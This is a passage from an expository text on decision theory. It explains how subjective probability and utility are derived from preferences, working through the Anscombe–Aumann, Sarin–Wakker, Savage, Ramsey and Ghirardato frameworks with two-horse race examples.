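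The best defence of indifference is that the mixed slip gives an even chance of £100 however the race ends, so a person who prefers the colour slip is avoiding an uncertainty that cannot affect their chances. The person can answer that they must choose before they know who wins, and that once the wheel stops they will hold a ticket they do not trust.

Sarin and Wakker avoid this argument because their acts contain no roulette lotteries, so every bet has a single stage. One preference order covers acts and lotteries, so the person can compare them directly. Sarin and Wakker use six axioms:

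1. Order: preferences are complete and transitive.
2. Monotonicity: a ticket on any event in the race is at least as good as £0 and no better than a sure £100.
3. Independence, for roulette lotteries only.
4. Continuity, for roulette lotteries only.
5. Additivity: for any two events in the race that cannot both happen, there are two stretches of the wheel that do not overlap, such that a ticket on each event is as good as a ticket on its stretch, and a ticket on "either event" is as good as a ticket on both stretches together.
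6. Probabilistic beliefs: if a ticket on each event is as good as a ticket on some stretch, then an act that pays various prizes on the events is as good as the lottery that pays the same prizes on the matching stretches.

These conditions hold exactly when the person ranks acts and lotteries together by expected utility, with one utility function for prizes and one probability for each event.

The proof starts with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which gives a utility function from the axioms for lotteries. Additivity gives every event a matching stretch of the wheel, whose unique length is the event's probability. It also makes the lengths add up. A ticket on "One or Two" is a sure £100, so the stretches for the two horses must fill the wheel. The sixth axiom then makes every act as good as its matching lottery, with the same expected utility.

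Sarin and Wakker's second set of axioms replaces the fifth and sixth axioms with event dominance and extends continuity to comparisons between lotteries and acts. Event dominance compares an act and a lottery that pay the same prizes. If, for every prize except the worst, the person likes a ticket on the event where the act pays that prize at least as much as a ticket on the stretch of the wheel where the lottery pays it, they must like the act at least as much as the lottery. The same holds with the act and lottery swapped. If the first condition holds and the person also strictly prefers the act's ticket for some prize that is better than the worst, they must strictly prefer the act.

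This is enough to make the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose someone matches One to 50% and Two to 30%. An act that pays £100 if One wins and £100 if Two wins must then be exactly as good as a lottery that pays £100 on a 50% stretch of the wheel, £100 on a separate 30% stretch and nothing on the rest, because the tickets match one by one. But the act is a sure £100 and the lottery is only an 80% chance of it, so they can't be equally good. If the answers were 60% and 50%, the lottery would pay £100 on a 60% stretch and £100 on the remaining 40%. The person prefers a ticket on Two to a ticket on 40% of the wheel, so by event dominance they must prefer the act to the lottery. That is also impossible, because both are a sure £100.

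None of this will persuade the person who prefers the colour slip. They match each horse to a 40% chance, which violates additivity as directly as it violates reversal of order. But with the single-stage theory, we can ask whether their answers for the two horses should add up to 100% without also asking what they think about the order of a wheel and a race.

The single-stage theory avoids Anscombe and Aumann's horse lotteries but can still represent them. In a 1996 draft, Sarin and Wakker do this by treating each combination of a winning horse and a number on the wheel as one state. A horse lottery is then an ordinary act that pays a definite sum in each state.

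### Bets that nobody could offer

As the three-horse example showed, Anscombe and Aumann's theory ranks far more acts than anyone could offer. With prizes from £0 to £100 in whole pence, there are about 100 million ways to assign a sure sum to each of two horses, even without the roulette lotteries. This is a problem for anyone who wants to observe preferences in choices, because nearly all the choices are imaginary. The problem is worse when the prizes are not money, because some acts may be impossible, such as one that gives a miserable wet stroll on a dry day.

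A defender can say that hypothetical questions are normal in this kind of interview, and that someone who can compare two real bets can usually compare a third, hypothetical one. That seems fair for small changes to familiar bets, but it is less convincing when there are 100 million hypothetical bets.

A better reply is that the theorem needs fewer acts. Sarin and Wakker require only the acts the person is considering, plus a ticket on each event on which those acts pay different prizes and on each combination of these events. For the two-horse race, that means adding a ticket on One, a ticket on Two, a sure £100 and a sure £0. Both their theorems hold on this small set.

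The theory still includes every roulette lottery over the prizes, but anyone with a wheel can offer these. The reduced set still relies on £100 being worth the same to the person whichever horse wins. This assumption fails if utility is state-dependent, which is a separate problem.

### A wheel that has nothing to do with the race

The colour slip and the mixed slip are equally good only if the wheel and the race are unconnected. Suppose a bettor suspects a fix and thinks red has a 70% chance if One wins but only a 30% chance if Two wins. The mixed slip then pays out 70% of the time whichever horse wins. If the bettor gives One a probability of 0.6, the colour slip pays out 54% of the time. This bettor should much prefer the mixed slip, and that preference is not irrational.

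Anscombe and Aumann's framework rules out such suspicions by giving the wheel the same chances whichever horse wins. In practice we can pick a wheel in another town. But the judgement that the wheel and the race are unconnected is itself a belief, and a theory that derives beliefs from preferences should perhaps derive this one too. Mongin (2019), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, makes a similar complaint about Savage, whose postulates establish a unique subjective probability but do not account for independence between events.

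Sarin and Wakker's derivation avoids the problem because none of their acts needs to depend on both the wheel and the race. Bastianello and Vergopoulos instead use two axioms, dominance and independence, to express the idea that the wheel and the race are unrelated. Dominance requires the person to rank bets on the wheel in the same way after learning which horse has won. Independence requires a match between a horse and a stretch of the wheel to still hold after the person learns some unrelated result on the wheel.

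The proof that the probabilities add up uses only a few swaps. Suppose that three horses are running, and that a person matches One to a 50% stretch and Two to a 30% stretch. Let x be the chance they would match to "One or Two". We also need an event with an even chance that is independent of all these stretches, and a fair coin will do, since it can count as part of the wheel. Consider a £100 ticket that pays only if the coin lands heads and One or Two wins. By the independence axiom, it is as good as a ticket that pays if the coin lands heads and the ball lands in a stretch of length x, which has a chance of x/2. Now change the ticket step by step:

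| | The ticket pays if | Why it is as good as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads, and One or Two wins | |
| 2 | heads and One wins, or tails and Two wins | dominance |
| 3 | heads and the ball lands in the 50% stretch, or tails and Two wins | independence |
| 4 | heads and the ball lands in the 50% stretch, or tails and the ball lands in the 30% stretch | independence |

Dominance justifies replacing the first ticket with the second because both give the same chance of the prize whichever horse wins. That chance is one half if One or Two wins and zero if the third horse does. The fourth ticket's chance no longer depends on the race. It is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, so x/2 is 0.4 and x is 80%, the sum of the two answers.

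A person who distrusts unknown chances may like the third ticket less than the second. The second ticket resembles the mixed slip, because the coin spreads the bet over two horses, and replacing One with a stretch of the wheel removes that protection. Bastianello and Vergopoulos therefore consider a weaker axiom, under which the second ticket is at least as good as the third. By the same chain of swaps, x is then at least 80%, so the weight of two events together can exceed the sum of their separate weights.

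Grabisch, Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility Through Stochastic Independence*, show that the wheel does not need known chances. They replace it with a second uncertain matter that has no given chances, so that a person might bet on the race and on tomorrow's weather. Their two key axioms express, in terms of choices, that the two matters are independent. The result is subjective expected utility with a product probability, so the probability of "One wins and it rains" is the probability that One wins times the probability of rain. They describe this as a purely subjective version of Anscombe and Aumann's theorem, and they extend it to theories in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do.

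*Subjective Probability and Stochastic Independence* also does not assume known chances. An observer can infer two forms of independence from a person's choices, and the paper's main axiom, Subjective Independence, requires them to be consistent with each other. This axiom plays the role that the ordinary independence axiom plays for lotteries.

These results considerably weaken the objection to objective chances. A theorist who dislikes such chances can keep much of Anscombe and Aumann's approach by finding two matters that the person regards as unrelated. This isn't always easy, since the weather may well affect the race, for example, but it seems a weaker requirement than a probability on which everyone agrees.

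### Monotonicity when the prizes are lotteries

When the prizes are sums of money, monotonicity is hard to dispute. A bet that pays more if One wins and the same if Two wins is a better bet. In Fishburn's version, however, the prizes are roulette lotteries, and monotonicity requires more. Trautmann and Wakker point out that it becomes a form of separability, meaning that the person's ranking of two lotteries they might face if One wins cannot depend on what they would get if Two wins.

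Allais's example shows why someone might break this condition if a win for One replaces the 34 tickets and a win for Two replaces the other 66.

| Bet | If One wins | If Two wins |
|---|---|---|
| A | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| B | 33 chances in 34 of $2,500, otherwise nothing | $2,400 |
| C | $2,400 | nothing |
| D | 33 chances in 34 of $2,500, otherwise nothing | nothing |

Many people would take A over B, because A is certain, and D over C, because they will probably get nothing anyway and may as well try for the extra $100. This pair of choices violates monotonicity. A and B differ only if One wins, so a person who prefers A must rank a sure $2,400 above the lottery, and by monotonicity must then like C at least as much as D. The argument does not depend on how likely they think One is to win, or on whether they have a probability for One.

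Schneider and Schonger (2015), in *An experimental test of the Anscombe-Aumann Monotonicity axiom*, tested this principle by adapting the Allais paradox to choices that involve both known chances and uncertain events. One study used American online workers and a natural source of uncertainty, and the other used European students and an urn with an unknown mix of contents. In both, the most common pattern of choices violated monotonicity, and violations were about as frequent as violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom. In the first version of the paper, Schneider and Schonger estimated that about half of people behaved in ways that no monotone theory of ambiguity aversion could describe.

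The 2019 *Management Science* version of *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity Axiom* reports three studies. The first found frequent and systematic violations of the axiom in the laboratory, and the second replicated them with online workers. The third, designed to explain the violations, suggests that the certainty effect, the special appeal of an outcome with no risk, plays a major role.

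That explanation may be incomplete. Jain and Nielsen (2024), in *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, tested choices with known chances across the full range of lotteries. They found that violations of independence away from certainty were much more common than violations towards it. If the preference for certainty depends so much on the lotteries, the size of the monotonicity violations probably does too.

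Confusion can also produce violations of monotonicity. Sharma and Vadovic (2010), in *Axiom of Monotonicity*, tested this condition, which Anscombe and Aumann share with Savage and de Finetti. They observed no violations when the states were easy to work out, but significant violations when the states were more obscure. Confusion is a less natural explanation for Schneider and Schonger's results, because their participants tended to violate monotonicity in the same direction.

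Defenders of monotonicity can accept all of this and still recommend the axiom as a standard of rational choice. They can say that once One has won, what the person would have received if Two had won is no longer available and should make no difference. The usual reply is that the two situations differ, because a person who misses a sure $2,400 may feel the loss more than one who expected nothing. But if disappointment matters to the person, it ought to count as part of the consequence. Then the lottery in B is not the same prize as the lottery in D, and the choices no longer violate the axiom. This saves monotonicity but weakens it somewhat, because almost any choice could satisfy the axiom if we redescribed the prizes freely enough.

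Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, show why it is hard to relax expected utility only slightly in a setting with both a race and a wheel. Their theorem concerns preferences over tables of prizes, like the one for the colour slip and the mixed slip. It assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that improving any single row or any single column improves the table. Together, these mild-sounding conditions imply that the person adds up values cell by cell, which rules out a special attraction to certainty or distrust of unknown chances.

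So a theorist who wants to allow for either must give up monotonicity for the rows or for the columns. For the person who distrusts the race, keeping it for the rows makes the two slips equally good, and keeping it for the columns makes the colour slip better. Fishburn's monotonicity applies to the rows, one for each horse. Li and colleagues judge keeping it for the rows the less plausible option, although most theories of ambiguity aversion do so.

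Several recent theories do not have this condition, including Simon Grant and Ben Polak's mean-dispersion preferences and Antoine Bommier's dual model. To accommodate these theories, Ghirardato and Pennesi designed subjective mixtures, which use the person's own preferences instead of a wheel.

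## Replacing the wheel with the person's own preferences

Anscombe and Aumann use the roulette wheel to identify prizes at equal steps of utility and to supply events of every probability to compare with a horse's chance of winning. A person's own preferences can serve both purposes. Ramsey and Savage built the scale from events that the person judges for themselves, and later theorists built it from the prizes.

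### Ramsey's fair coin

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, long before anyone derived subjective probability from a wheel. He only sketched his method, and Elliott reconstructs the steps in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* (2017). Ramsey assumed that people come close to maximising expected utility when they think carefully about a choice.

The first step is to find an event that the person thinks is exactly as likely as not. Suppose somebody is about to hand them a banknote, and they can choose between "£100 if its serial number is even, nothing if odd" and "nothing if even, £100 if odd". If they are indifferent between these bets and prefer £100 to nothing, then by expected utility they must think even and odd equally likely. The serial number now works as a fair coin for this person, though nobody has told them any chances.

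The second step uses this coin to compare differences in utility. With a probability of one half, "w if even, z if odd" is as good as "x if even, y if odd" exactly when u(w) + u(z) = u(x) + u(y), which is the same as

u(w) − u(x) = u(y) − u(z).

The person in the running example, whose utility for £x is √x/10, would be indifferent between "£64 if even, £4 if odd" and "£36 if even, £16 if odd". So going from £36 to £64 adds as much utility as going from £4 to £16. They would also be indifferent between "£100 if even, nothing if odd" and a sure £25, so the utility of £25 is halfway between those of nothing and £100. Ramsey's axioms require such a midpoint between any two outcomes, and therefore infinitely many outcomes.

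The last step is to put these utilities into the formula from the first section, which gives this person's probability of 0.6 for One.

Ramsey saw that the event itself might matter to the person. For a farmer in a drought, £100 with rain is better than £100 without it, so a bet on rain mixes the value of the money with the value of the weather. Ramsey therefore required an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference to the value of any outcome that leaves it open. His test swaps the prizes between the case where the proposition is true and the case where it is false, so each prize must be possible in both cases. He had first described outcomes as whole possible worlds, but a complete world already settles whether the proposition is true, so it is possible in only one case.

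Ramsey's definition of neutrality relies on logical atomism, the doctrine that the world consists of basic facts, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. Few philosophers now accept it. Jordan Howard Sobel also objected that almost nothing is neutral for anyone. You may not care whether a politician has an even number of hairs, but you would care in a world where you had bet money on it. Elliott answers that Ramsey's comparison involves two worlds with the same winnings that differ only in the number of hairs. He still thinks Ramsey's dependence on neutral propositions is a serious fault, and proves several theorems without them. He notes that the difficulty disappears when each prize already settles the condition of the bet, because the condition then adds nothing to the prize. An interviewer who deals in small sums of money can probably ignore these problems and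 use the banknote.

The choices Ramsey imagined are a greater problem for an interviewer. He supposed we could persuade the subject that we had the power of the Almighty, then offer a choice between whole courses of the world. Richard Jeffrey objected that believing this would change many of the opinions we wanted to measure. Richard Bradley suggests asking people to choose as if the options were available. Anscombe and Aumann's defenders deal with bets that nobody could offer in the same way.

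The test for a fair coin works for some people who do not maximise expected utility. Neth points out that a risk-weighted person who doesn't mind which side carries the better prize must think the sides equally probable, because equal weights imply equal probabilities. So the bettor who squares probabilities will treat the banknote as a fair coin. But Ramsey's second step leads to the same error as using the roulette wheel, because it puts £25 halfway between nothing and £100 for a bettor who values it a quarter as much as £100.

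Distrust of unknown chances causes similar trouble. Someone who matches each horse in a two-horse race to a 40% chance would be indifferent between tickets on them, so Ramsey's method would assign each horse a probability of 1/2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, his definition presupposes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to one. The two 40% answers add up to only 80%, so Ramsey's method would put the midpoint of the two prizes too low.

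### Savage's ever finer events

Savage allowed the prizes to be anything at all, as few as two, and put all the richness into the states. His first six axioms, in plain words, are these:

1. Order: preferences among acts are complete and transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequence in some event, the person's ranking of them does not depend on what that consequence is.
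3. Monotonicity: someone who prefers £25 to £9 also prefers an act that pays £25 in an event to one that pays £9 in it and is otherwise the same, unless they treat the event as virtually impossible.
4. Independence of beliefs from tastes: if a person would rather have £100 riding on event A than on event B, they would also rather have £25 riding on A than on B, or any other good prize in place of a worse one.
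5. Non-triviality: the person prefers some consequence to another.
6. Small-event continuity: if f is better than g, then for any consequence we can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that putting this consequence into f or g in any one of them leaves f better.

A seventh axiom covers acts with infinitely many different consequences.

Pawitan and Lee illustrate the second axiom with a three-horse race. A person who prefers a £100 ticket on A to a £100 ticket on B should still prefer it if both tickets also pay £100 when C wins. Savage's illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republican candidate won the next election, would also buy it if the Democrat won, and so decides to buy. Pawitan and Lee think this example better suits the dominance principle, because the businessman compares two acts and the axiom concerns four.

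The fourth axiom implies that a person's choices among tickets depend only on which events they think more likely. The second implies that if they think A more likely than B, they also think "A or C" more likely than "B or C", provided that C cannot occur together with A or B, just as an ordering of probabilities requires. The sixth axiom turns this ordering into numerical probabilities.

The sixth axiom fails if the states specify only which of two horses wins. The person in the example prefers the ticket on One to the ticket on Two, and the states can't be divided more finely than into One winning and Two winning. Making the ticket on Two also pay £100 if One wins turns it into a sure £100, which is better than the ticket on One.

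Kopylov's *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains* explains how a richer set of states avoids this. Suppose each state also specifies the results of an endless series of coin tosses. Three tosses divide the states into eight events. If the person thinks the coin is fair, making the ticket on Two also pay £100 in any one of these events raises its chance of winning from 40% to at most 52.5%, so the ticket on One is still better. Bets that are closer in value need more tosses, and no fixed number is enough for every pair of bets. The person need not think the coin is fair, because any sufficiently long sequence of results will seem unlikely enough.

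Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, show how to derive a probability from such events. The method starts with an unlikely event, then finds a second event, outside the first, that the person thinks equally likely, then a third outside both, and so on until what remains is less likely than the first event. If this produces 100 equally likely events and a remainder, each of the 100 has a probability between 1/101 and 1/100. If the person thinks One's victory more likely than 60 of these events together but not more likely than 61, their probability for One lies between 60/101 and 61/100, or between 0.594 and 0.61. With 1,000 events, and One between 600 and 601 of them, it lies between 0.599 and 0.601. As the divisions get finer, these bounds converge to a single number.

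The same events then serve to measure utility. The person in the example finds a sure £25 as good as £100 in an event with probability one half, so u(25) = 0.5. To reach expected utility, Savage converted acts into lotteries and applied the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but Abdellaoui and Wakker work with the acts directly. In the act [£25, £9], they would replace the £25 with a ticket that pays £100 in half of the cases where One wins, and the £9 with one that pays £100 in 30% of the cases where Two wins. By the sure-thing principle, each replacement leaves the act as good as before, whatever it pays elsewhere. The resulting act pays £100 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42.

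Savage's theorem is that preferences satisfy the six axioms exactly when the person maximises expected utility with a probability under which any event can be divided in any proportion. The probability is unique, and the utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

### The price of Savage's states

Savage needed a great many events as well as infinitely many states. In his theorem, if the person can bet on each event in an infinite sequence, they must also be able to bet on "at least one of these happens". Kopylov uses the coin tosses to show how demanding this is. A bet on the first ten tosses is easy to understand, but if we keep combining such events in infinite sequences, we reach events that no one could describe step by step, and the person must rank acts that depend on them. Savage found it peculiar to use infinite combinations of events to derive a probability that only has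 to add up over finite ones. Kopylov proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require infinite combinations, in which the axioms apply only to acts that depend on a smaller class of events, the ones the person is willing to give probabilities to.

Abdellaoui and Wakker instead weaken the sixth axiom, replacing it with two conditions. The first rules out infinite sequences of equally likely events that cannot happen together, unless the events are virtually impossible. The second, solvability, requires that if improving an act's prize throughout some event makes the act better than another, then improving the prize in only part of that event can make the two equally good. These conditions allow some races with finitely many horses, but only if the person thinks all the horses equally likely and every prize is as good as one of just two.

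Both limits come from solvability. If One has a probability of 0.6 and Two has 0.4, the person prefers the ticket on One, so solvability requires some part of "One wins" to be exactly as likely as "Two wins". But "One wins" is a single state and can't be divided. A third prize causes the same problem even when the horses are equally likely to win. The ticket "£25 if One wins" lies between nothing and "£100 if One wins", so solvability requires £100 in some part of "One wins" to be exactly as good as the £25 ticket.

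Other theorists assumed a rich set of prizes instead of a rich set of states. *Savage's theorem with a finite number of states* (Gul 1992) derives expected utility for finitely many states, mainly from continuity and an analogue of the independence axiom. *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* (Hens 1992) keeps the sure-thing principle, replaces the sixth axiom with continuity in the consequences, and assumes smooth preferences. Its new axiom requires that small trades starting from a sure sum have the same rate of exchange whatever the sum. The person in the example, holding a sure £16, would give up 1.5p if Two wins to gain 1p if One wins. They would make the same trade if they held a sure £64, because although a penny is then worth less to them, it is worth less by the same amount whichever horse wins. The rate of exchange, 1.5, is the ratio of the two probabilities,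 0.6/0.4.

In *Almost-objective uncertainty* (2004), Machina kept Savage's rich states but looked in them for something very like a roulette wheel. He assumes that the states include a continuous quantity, such as the winner's exact finishing time. The event that the sixth decimal place of this time, in seconds, is even consists of a huge number of tiny intervals, which alternate with equally tiny intervals where the digit is odd. Even if a person thinks a fast time much more likely than a slow one, they will find each even interval about as good to bet on as the odd interval next to it, provided their willingness to bet varies smoothly with the time. The whole event therefore has a probability of about one half, and using later decimal places brings the probability as close to one half as we like.

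Everyone with such smooth preferences agrees on these likelihoods, whether or not they maximise expected utility, and treats the events as independent of other matters, such as which horse wins. A real roulette wheel works in much the same way, because tiny differences in the spin determine where the ball lands. So if the uncertainty includes something continuous and preferences are smooth, a theorist who starts with only personal opinions can still explain why people agree about the wheel.

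### Finding the midpoint of two prizes

A race between two horses contains no fair coin and no fine events. In 2003 Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues, in *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, showed that a single uncertain event is enough to measure utility, even if nobody knows how likely the person thinks it is. They assume what they call a biseparable preference. For any event E and any prizes x and y, with x at least as good as y, the bet that pays x if E happens and y otherwise has the value

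V = ρ(E)u(x) + (1 − ρ(E))u(y).

The weight ρ(E) lies between zero and one, and an event has at least as much weight as any event it contains. The weights need not be probabilities, so those of One and Two may add up to more or less than one. The formula applies only to bets with two prizes. Acts with more prizes can follow another rule, as long as replacing the prize in each state with one at least as good never makes the act worse. Many theories fit this description, including expected utility.

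Two more assumptions complete the definition. First, there must be an "essential" event, one for which some bet is strictly better than its worse prize and strictly worse than its better prize. Second, the utilities of the prizes must fill an interval. Sums in whole pence leave gaps, so from here on a prize may be any sum between £0 and £100.

The aim is to find a prize halfway between £100 and £0 in utility, using only bets on the race. An interviewer can test £25 in three steps:

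1. Find the sure sum that is as good as [£100, £25], which pays £100 if One wins and £25 if Two wins. The person in the example says £64.
2. Find the sure sum that is as good as [£25, £0]. The person says £9.
3. Ask the person to compare [£64, £9] with [£100, £0].

The person is indifferent in the third step because their utilities for £64 and £9 are 0.8 and 0.3, and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the value of the original bet. So £25 is the midpoint. The interviewer sees only the answers £64 and £9 and the final indifference, and doesn't need to know the utilities or probabilities. If the interviewer had tried £36, the first two answers would have been £70.56 and £12.96. The person prefers [£70.56, £12.96] to [£100, £0], so the interviewer should try a smaller amount next.

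For any act f, let c(f) be the sure prize that is as good as f. Ghirardato and colleagues call z a preference average of x and y if z lies between them in preference and [x, y] is as good as [c([x, z]), c([z, y])].

The bettor who squares probabilities has a weight of 0.36 for One and also values the ticket on One at £36. Asked the same questions with a trial value of £25, they say £52 and £9 in the first two steps. They value [£52, £9] at only £24.48, well below £36, so £25 is too low for them. A trial value of £50 gives £68 and £18, and they value [£68, £18] at exactly £36, so their midpoint is £50, which is correct. The roulette wheel gave £25 for both people. Ghirardato and colleagues had already noted in the 2001 version of their paper that people's distortion of known chances does not affect the method.

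### Why the unknown weight cancels

Ghirardato and Pennesi explain the method with von Neumann's trick for making a fair coin from a biased one. If you toss a biased coin twice and the tosses are independent, heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, whatever the bias. So you can ignore the other two results and bet on which of these comes first.

Similarly, One and Two could race twice, with the second race independent of the first. The bet [£100, £0] on the first race pays the sums in the third column.

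| Winner of first race, second race | Probability | [£100, £0] on the first race | With £25 in the middle rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, One | 0.36 | £100 | £100 |
| One, Two | 0.24 | £100 | £25 |
| Two, One | 0.24 | £0 | £25 |
| Two, Two | 0.16 | £0 | £0 |

The two columns of payments differ only in the middle rows, where one pays £100 or nothing with equal probabilities and the other pays £25 either way. Someone who finds the two bets equally good must therefore assign £25 a utility halfway between those of nothing and £100.

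If One wins the first race, the last column amounts to the bet [£100, £25] on a second race, and the person has said that this bet is as good as £64. If Two wins, it amounts to the bet [£25, £0], which is as good as £9. These sure sums can replace the second race, so only the first has to be run.

The proof that this always works is short. Write r for the weight of the essential event, and let z lie between x and y in preference. Then

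V([x, z]) = r u(x) + (1 − r)u(z) and V([z, y]) = r u(z) + (1 − r)u(y).

The first bet is at least as good as the second, so its sure equivalent is the better prize in the compound bet and also gets the weight r. The value of the compound bet is

r² u(x) + 2r(1 − r)u(z) + (1 − r)² u(y).

By definition, z is a preference average when this equals r u(x) + (1 − r)u(y). Since r − r² and (1 − r) − (1 − r)² are both r(1 − r), moving the terms for x and y to one side leaves

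2r(1 − r)u(z) = r(1 − r)(u(x) + u(y)).

The weight r is neither zero nor one, so we can divide by 2r(1 − r), which shows that u(z) is half of u(x) + u(y). The steps are reversible, so every midpoint passes the test. A midpoint always exists because the utilities form an interval. Since r has cancelled, every essential event gives the same midpoint.

The condition that z lies between x and y is necessary. Suppose someone values money proportionally and gives One a weight of 0.8 and Two a weight of zero. Let x and y both be £1 and z be £2. This person values [£1, £2] at £1 and [£2, £1] at £1.80. They also value [£1, £1.80] at £1, the same as [£1, £1]. Without the condition, £2 would therefore count as the average of £1 and £1.

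In 1992 Gul used a simpler average. He assumed an event with a probability of one half, like Ramsey's, and took the sure prize that is as good as [x, y] on that event. Chew Soo Hong and Edi Karni extended this to any essential event in 1994. In the race, their average of £100 and £0 would be £36, which has a utility of 0.6. Such averages were enough for their theorem, but Ghirardato and colleagues point out that these averages cannot be combined like mixtures on a wheel. The second layer of sure sums in the preference average corrects for the unequal weights.

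### Mixing acts without a wheel

Repeating the procedure gives other proportions. The average of £100 and £25 is £56.25, with a utility of 0.75, so it counts as a mixture of three parts £100 to one part £0. By continuity, we can approach any other proportion in the same way. These mixtures follow the same rules as mixtures on a wheel. For example, the order of the two prizes makes no difference, and a mixture of mixtures reduces to a single mixture.

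Acts can then be mixed state by state. The equal subjective mixture of [£25, £9] and [£9, £25] pays the person's subjective average of £25 and £9 whether One or Two wins. For the person in the example this is £16, the same value as the objective mixture. For the bettor who squares probabilities, the subjective mixture is a sure £17, but the objective mixture is worth only £13.

Ghirardato and colleagues use a very similar bettor to show an advantage of their approach. A person who distorts known chances cannot satisfy Schmeidler's axioms when the mixtures are objective, but can satisfy them when the mixtures are subjective.

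Once we have subjective mixtures, we can copy Fishburn's axioms and most of his proof to show that a biseparable preference satisfies independence for all subjective mixtures exactly when it is subjective expected utility. Suppose someone gives One a weight of 0.5 and Two a weight of 0.3, so the ticket on One is as good to them as a sure prize m with a utility of 0.5. By independence, they should still be equally good after each is mixed equally with the ticket on Two. Mixing the two tickets gives a utility of 0.5 whichever horse wins. Mixing m with the ticket on Two gives a utility of 0.25 if One wins and 0.75 if Two wins, which is worth 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, so this person violates independence. If the weights are a and b, the first mixture is worth 1/2 and the second is worth (a + b)/2, so independence requires the weights to add up to one, as probabilities do.

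To find the probability of One, the interviewer needs the utility of £36, the sure sum that is as good as the ticket on One. Five averages give £25, £56.25, £39.06, £31.64 and £35.25, with utilities of 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.59375. So the utility of £36, and with it the probability of One, lies between 0.594 and 0.625, and further averages narrow this to 0.6. This settles whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.7, which the prices of the two tickets in the first section could not.

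As with a wheel, weaker forms of independence give theories in which the weights on events need not be additive. Ghirardato and colleagues also use subjective mixtures for Truman Bewley's theory, in which people cannot compare every pair of acts. The basic assumption has to change for this theory, because biseparable preferences are complete.

Subjective mixtures also help show whether it matters if the wheel spins before or after the race. Mixing state by state corresponds to a spin after the race. For a spin before the race, Ghirardato and Pennesi find the sure prize that is as good as each act and take the subjective mixture of those prizes. The person in the example values [£25, £9] at £17.64 and [£9, £25] at £14.44, and the subjective mixture of these two sums is £16, the same as the state-by-state mixture. The results differ for someone with the same utility for money who gives each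 horse a weight of 0.4 and is offered the tickets [£100, £0] and [£0, £100]. Either ticket is worth £16 to them, so mixing the sure prizes also gives £16, but mixing the tickets state by state gives £25 whichever horse wins.

Ghirardato and Pennesi prove that a person is indifferent to the timing of the mixture, for all acts and proportions, exactly when V averages over subjective mixtures, which amounts to independence. So reversal of order, which Fishburn built into his definition of an act, becomes an axiom that a person may reject. However, the early mixture is only a sure prize that the theorist calculates, and no one asks the person to consider an actual spin before the race. Anyone who doubts that people value such a spin by averaging will therefore not accept the comparison.

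### One well-behaved event

The 2003 construction assumes that the biseparable formula holds for every event and that preferences are monotone. Ghirardato and Pennesi need the formula only for bets on a single event E that give the better prize if E happens.

This allows some odd preferences, such as those of a person who values an act at its expected utility minus half the standard deviation of its utility, a simple case of Grant and Polak's mean-dispersion theory. Suppose this person thinks ten horses are equally likely to win a race. A free ticket that pays £100 if a particular horse wins has an expected utility of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its value is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05. They would rather have nothing than the ticket, which violates monotonicity. But if E is the event that one of five chosen horses wins, a bet that pays x on E and y otherwise is worth u(x)/4 + 3u(y)/4,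 which has the required form. So preference averages still measure this person's utility correctly. Few people would defend turning down the ticket, but a method for measuring utility is more useful if it also works for people whose choices look mistaken.

Ghirardato and Pennesi state two conditions on the event E in terms of choices. First, improving either prize in a bet on E must improve the bet, as long as the better prize stays on E. Second, the person must not mind swapping the two middle prizes in a compound bet. In the race example, with £64 and £9 as the middle prizes, the person finds [£100, £64] as good as £84.64 and [£9, £0] as good as £3.24. After the swap, [£100, £9] is as good as £51.84 and [£64, £0] as good as £23.04. The acts [£84.64, £3.24] and [£51.84, £23.04] are equally good, as the second condition requires, because both have an expected utility of 0.624. In the story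 of the two races, not minding the swap means thinking "One, then Two" exactly as likely as "Two, then One". Given order and continuity, the two conditions hold exactly when the formula does for E.

The first condition is not enough by itself, as an example from Ghirardato and Pennesi shows. The prizes run from 0 to 10, and the person values each at its face value. They give E a weight of 0.3 when the better prize is 5 or less, but a weight of 0.2 + 0.02(10 − x) when the better prize x is more than 5. A chance of a large prize thus counts for a little less. The midpoint of 6 and 2 is obviously 4, but the method gives 3.84:

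- With 6 as the better prize the weight is 0.28, so the bet of 6 on E and 2 otherwise is worth 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 2 = 3.12.
- The bet of 6 on E and 3.84 otherwise is worth 0.28 × 6 + 0.72 × 3.84 = 4.44.
- The bet of 3.84 on E and 2 otherwise is worth 0.3 × 3.84 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.55.
- The compound bet of 4.44 on E and 2.55 otherwise also has a weight of 0.3, because its better prize is below 5. It is worth 3.12, the same as the original bet.

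The weight does not cancel because it is 0.28 in two of the bets and 0.3 in the other two. The method works when both prizes are below 5. For 4 and 2, for example, it correctly gives 3. An interviewer could detect the problem by swapping the middle prizes.

In the more general construction, two events may each satisfy the formula and still give different midpoints for the same pair of prizes, so the mixtures can depend on which event the interviewer chose. The assumptions of the 2003 paper rule this out. Ghirardato and Pennesi have to add the condition that the midpoints agree, which an interviewer can check by finding the midpoint with two different events.

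### What the prizes must supply

The method works with two horses but needs a continuum of prizes. That is a reasonable idealisation for money, but less so for Savage's omelets, where the interviewer would need an outcome exactly halfway between six eggs and none, then one halfway between that and six, and so on. Anscombe and Aumann can use just two horses and two prizes because the wheel provides lotteries between the prizes at any odds.

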